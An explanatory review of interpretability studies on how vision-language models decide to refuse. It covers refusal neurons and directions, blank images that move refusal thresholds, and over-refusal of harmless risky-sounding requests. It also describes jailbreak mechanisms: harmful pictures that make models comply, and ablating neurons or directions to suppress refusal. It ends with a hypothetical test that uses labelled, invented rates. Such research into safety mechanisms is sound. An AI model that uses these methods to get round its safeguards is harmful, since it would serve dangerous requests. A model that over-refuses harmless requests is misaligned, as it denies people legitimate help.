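A VLM may recognize something dangerous in a picture and still answer as if it were harmless. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in a pilot test that a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the harm was in the text, but only 53.3% when it was in the image. They then read 200 unsafe replies by Qwen3-VL-8B to requests that were harmful only in combination with a picture.

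In 37% of these replies, the model seemed to ignore the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but did not treat it as a safety matter. For example, when a user asked about replacing parts of an unnamed mechanical item, the model identified the item in the picture as a firearm and then gave advice. Here the model represents the same content as a person would, but that content does not change whether it refuses.

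Xiao and colleagues also compared explicit and innocent wordings of requests that had the same unsafe picture and underlying intention. The activations for the two wordings were similar in general meaning and differed mainly along an axis for refusal. The researchers then calculated the average difference in activations between explicit requests that models refused and picture-based requests that they answered. Adding this difference to the activations for the picture-based requests made refusal more likely. At some layers, it affected risky inputs much more than harmless ones, which suggests that the models could have refused but the pictures did not trigger refusal strongly enough.

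They also report that harmful words received 16.2% of the model's attention to text, while harmful parts of pictures received 3.0% of its attention to the image. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a request has few tokens and a picture has hundreds, so each part of a picture would get a small share even if the model used it properly.

### Neurons for text and directions for pictures

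Li and colleagues searched their ten models for neurons that cause refusal. They screened about a million neurons per model for those whose activity differed between harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered. Then they set each promising neuron to its average activity on harmless requests and measured how much the probability of refusal fell, using 300 other neurons as a control. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, they ran the search three times, each time holding the neurons already found at those averages.

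For text requests, this search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, or 88 on average, which is less than 0.01% of the total. Holding all of them at their harmless averages reduced refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 points on average. The same search with harmful pictures found between zero and nine neurons per model, and these had almost no effect on refusals of openly harmful requests.

When the models were asked to list steps for an activity in a harmful scene, holding the text neurons at their average values for harmless inputs cut refusals by about 20 points on average. Doing the same with the visual neurons changed refusals by between −7 and +24 points. So a substantial part of the refusal of harmful pictures seems to depend on neurons that are also used for text.

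In some models, though, the text neurons control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. On one set of 200 requests, holding these neurons fixed in Qwen3.5-9B reduced stock phrases such as "I cannot" by 30.5 points, but reduced refusals as judged by GPT-4o by only 7.5 points.

The researchers also looked for the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, and removed different numbers of them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL.

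| Directions removed | Change in refusals, text | Change in refusals, pictures | Pictures, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 points | −33 points | −11 points |
| 50 | −6 points | −53 points | −25 points |

The pattern was similar in three other models. Li and colleagues concluded from it that capturing safety takes about 5 directions for text and at least 50 for pictures. This is weaker evidence than the neuron search provides.

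The text directions removed very few refusals, so the plateau at 5 directions may only mean that the method missed most of what controls refusal of text. Random directions also reduced refusals of pictures. With their effect subtracted, the reduction grew only from 22 points with 5 directions to 28 points with 50.

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* reports that the direction separating safe from unsafe inputs was nearly the same whether the difference lay in the request or in the image, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. Models may therefore use a common direction when they have to give a verdict, even if refusals of images also depend on much else.

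If refusal of pictures is spread over many directions, a program can raise refusal with an image in many ways, and a skull in one result would show only one of them. If refusal of pictures depends largely on the neurons for text, writing may be the easiest way to raise it, which would be another reason for text-like patterns to appear in optimized images.

### A blank image changes refusal

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, such as a question about creating a fake online persona for a prank. No request mentioned an image. They tested 17 open VLMs, five of them with reasoning both off and on, for a total of 22 settings.

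The canvas clearly changed the models' readiness to refuse in 17 of the 22 settings. The models became stricter in ten of those settings and looser in seven. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests without an image and 74.1% with the canvas. One version of LLaVA instead refused fewer of the harmful requests, down from 61.8% to 29.3%.

Zhang and colleagues measured these changes with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose that a model gives each request a score for how harmful it seems, and refuses if the score is above a threshold t. The scores of harmful requests follow a normal distribution with mean μ_H, and those of harmless requests one with mean μ_F, both with a standard deviation of 1. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function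 z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(H) = μ_H − t and z(F) = μ_F − t. The study's two measures are then

c = −½(z(H) + z(F)) = t − ½(μ_H + μ_F)

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = μ_H − μ_F

The refusal threshold c is how far t lies above the midpoint between the two means, so a lower c means more refusals. The separation d′ is larger when the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The calculation for Qwen3-VL-2B follows.

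| | No image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, H | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| z(H) | 1.29 | 1.85 |
| Harmless requests refused, F | 40.0% | 74.1% |
| z(F) | −0.25 | 0.65 |
| Threshold, c | −0.52 | −1.25 |
| Separation, d′ | 1.54 | 1.20 |

With the canvas, the threshold fell by 0.73, meaning the model became readier to refuse almost anything. Zhang and colleagues report this as a shift of +0.73 because the model became stricter. The separation also fell, so the model was slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who looked only at the harmful requests would wrongly conclude that the canvas had made the model safer.

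A lower threshold and a higher score for every request have the same effect on c, which depends only on the distance between the threshold and the scores, so the formula can't show which one occurred. In the stricter models, a higher score for every request would fit the finding by D'Incà and colleagues that images in general push activations along the refusal direction.

### Photographs and filler text

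Replacing the canvas with an everyday photograph usually made little difference. Across the 22 settings, the shift caused by the canvas correlated at 0.97 with the shift caused by a single photograph and at 0.93 with the shift caused by a varied set of twenty. The table gives the shifts for some models, including those caused by neutral filler text sent in place of an image.

| Model | Blank image | One photograph | Twenty photographs | Filler text |
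|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.73 | +0.86 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 3 | +0.69 | +0.63 | +0.67 | +0.87 |
| Kimi-VL Instruct | +0.64 | +0.52 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | +0.52 | +0.53 | +0.43 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | −0.54 | −0.49 | −0.56 | −0.08 |
| LLaVA 1.5, "Mixed" | +0.48 | +0.69 | +0.66 | +0.07 |
| LLaVA 1.5, "Clean" | −0.85 | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.11 |

In Gemma 3, filler text had at least as much effect as an image, so the longer input may explain the shift. This was unusual, since filler failed to reproduce the shift in 11 of 15 settings when Zhang and colleagues matched its length to the image in each model. Kimi-VL was a different kind of exception. The varied photographs had much less effect than the canvas, so the content of the image must have mattered.

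Images made one version of Qwen3-VL-8B stricter and the other looser, and the two versions of LLaVA split the same way. How a model was trained therefore seems to determine the direction of the effect, though the researchers could not explain the direction for any particular model.

All the photographs showed everyday things. The experiment is good evidence that an image can change refusal without showing anything relevant, but it did not test whether a harmful scene would have changed refusal more.

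In most of the settings Zhang and colleagues tested, the image came after the request. These models process their input from left to right, so the canvas changed the final decision to refuse without changing how the models represented the words of the request. In Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, the researchers measured the average change that the canvas made to the activations at the last token of the input. Adding that change to the activations for 100 harmless requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it for the same requests with the canvas lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect.

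### How both studies can be right

Li and colleagues concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text of the request and not on the image. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect. The studies have several models in common, and their measurements agree well where they overlap. For Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, they found these refusal rates:

| Requests | Study | No image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
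| Openly harmful | Li and colleagues | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Openly harmful | Zhang and colleagues | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| Harmless and unrelated | Li and colleagues | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Harmless but risky-sounding | Zhang and colleagues | 50.3% | 77.6% |

The large effect appears only with borderline requests, which Li and colleagues did not use. They also kept only harmful intentions that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text, so there was little room for an image to raise refusals further.

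By the threshold calculation, this model's shift of 0.52 raises a refusal rate of 50% to about 70%, but raises 97% to only 99% and 2% to about 6%. The choice of requests therefore matters a lot. The model may be equally affected in all three cases, but the change is easy to see only when the refusal rate starts near 50%.

Zhang and colleagues showed that the image affects refusal, but the text may still matter more. Changing the request raised this model's refusal rate from 2% to 97%, a larger effect than any image had in either study. What an image shows matters mainly when the request depends on it. Readable harmful text usually has the strongest effect of any image content, although with harmless requests, the two Qwen3.5 models that Li and colleagues tested refused more often for harmful scenes than for harmful text.

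A blank image would probably not make a model refuse a question about bread crust, because the question is far from borderline. But a researcher who wants to raise refusals with an optimized image may well choose borderline requests, because they are the easiest to turn into refusals. Much of the increase in refusals could then come from the presence of an image, whatever it shows.

### Harmful pictures that make refusal less likely

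Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, paired openly harmful requests with related pictures and hid the pictures under different amounts of noise. LLaVA 1.5 complied more often when the harmful content showed more clearly, although more obvious harm might seem likely to prompt more refusals. For requests that came with five different pictures, the model also complied more often when the picture matched the request more closely.

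Wei and colleagues argue that the model recognizes the harm but fails to refuse. Many of its harmful replies contained warnings, and its activations for harmful replies differed from those for both refusals and harmless inputs. The researchers computed the direction from the average activation for refused inputs to the average activation for harmful replies, then measured how far each picture moved the activations along it. Removing that movement cut the rate of harmful replies on one dataset from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing a random direction left it at 84.2%. The direction clearly affects whether the model complies, but this does not explain why a clearer picture should push the activations along it.

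Part of the explanation may be that the study counted any reply the judges did not find harmful, including vague ones, as a refusal. A clear, relevant picture might have made the replies more specific without making the model more likely to comply.

The effect may also be limited to older models. Wei and colleagues ran the noise test only on LLaVA 1.5. That model gave harmful replies 84.9% of the time on one dataset, while Qwen3-VL-8B did so 2.4% of the time on the same dataset.

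Still, when a skull appears in an image optimized to reduce refusal, it could be there to illustrate the harmful request rather than to make the request look innocent.

### Refusals with no harm to detect

A model can also refuse because a picture doesn't show what it needs to answer a question. Without any added instruction, the three VLMs that Suresh and colleagues tested refused 13.9%, 26.6% and 34.7% of 900 harmless but unanswerable questions about pictures. Of these 676 refusals, 465 cited missing or unclear evidence, 211 gave no clear reason, and none cited safety. The same models never refused when asked only to describe the pictures.

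Supervised fine-tuning on unanswerable questions made this kind of refusal far more common. Afterward, the three models refused between 88% and 95% of the test questions but still described every picture when asked. So training can make refusal depend strongly on an image's content without teaching the model anything about harm.

If the program that optimizes an image covers a photograph with grain or strange shapes, the model may refuse a question about the photograph because it can no longer make out the answer. A viewer who sees a skull among those shapes could easily mistake the refusal for caution about poison.

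### A test with four images

The following test is hypothetical, and its refusal rates are invented. A researcher starts with a blank grey canvas and optimizes it to make a VLM refuse more of 400 harmless requests that sound risky. People given no hints agree that the optimized image shows a skull. The researcher then sends the same requests with each of four images: the optimized image, a hand-drawn version of the skull, a scrambled version of the optimized image, and the blank canvas.

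An artist who has not seen the optimized image draws the skull from the strangers' descriptions, at the same size and contrast, so that none of the original grain gets into the drawing. To make the scrambled version, the researcher uses the fact that any image is a sum of waves:

I(x) = Σ_k A_k cos(k · x + φ_k)

A_k is the strength of wave k and φ_k is its phase, which sets where its peaks fall. Keeping every A_k but choosing the phases at random produces an image that has the same spectrum, meaning the same amounts of coarse and fine detail, but doesn't show a skull.

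The table shows four possible results.

| What causes the refusals | No image | Blank | Scrambled | Hand-drawn | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skull | 20% | 24% | 25% | 56% | 60% |
| The general texture | 20% | 24% | 57% | 26% | 60% |
| The exact pixels | 20% | 24% | 25% | 26% | 60% |
| Any image at all | 20% | 58% | 59% | 57% | 60% |

With 400 requests, a rate of 24% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the researcher should ignore differences of 1 or 2 points.

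If the drawing works almost as well as the optimized image, that supports step 3, that the visible content changes refusal. It also partly supports step 2, that the model represents the same content that viewers see. But the model might respond the same way to any dark drawing with two round holes, so the researcher should also test an owl drawn in the same style. If the owl leaves refusals at about 25%, the skull explains the effect better than the dark shape and holes do.

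If only the scrambled image works, the strangers were right about what the image shows, but the skull has nothing to do with the refusals, so step 1 holds and step 3 fails. If neither the drawing nor the scrambled image works, the cause lies in details that both lose, such as the precise grain. The skull might still contribute in combination with that grain, but there is no evidence that it matters by itself. If the blank canvas works as well as everything else, the pattern has no effect to explain.

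Real results would probably be mixed. If the drawing produced 42% refusals and the other rates stayed as in the first row, the drawing would raise refusals by 18 points over the blank image, compared with 36 for the optimized image, so the skull would be enough to produce half of the effect.

None of these outcomes establishes step 4, the claim that safety training makes refusal depend on skulls in ordinary use. To test that claim, the researcher needs ordinary photographs of skulls and of other objects, and a copy of the model from before safety training. Suppose the safety-trained model refuses 50% of the requests with skulls and 26% of those with other objects, while the earlier copy refuses 8% and 6%. The gap is 24 points after safety training and 2 points before it. Two small percentages can't differ by much, so it is safer to compare the values of z, which differ by 0.64 after training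 and 0.15 before. By either measure, refusal depends more on skulls after safety training, which supports step 4.

The researcher should also read the refusals. If the reason given in most of the additional refusals is that the picture is unclear or irrelevant, training has made the model more likely to refuse when a picture is confusing, and the skull is not acting as a sign of danger.
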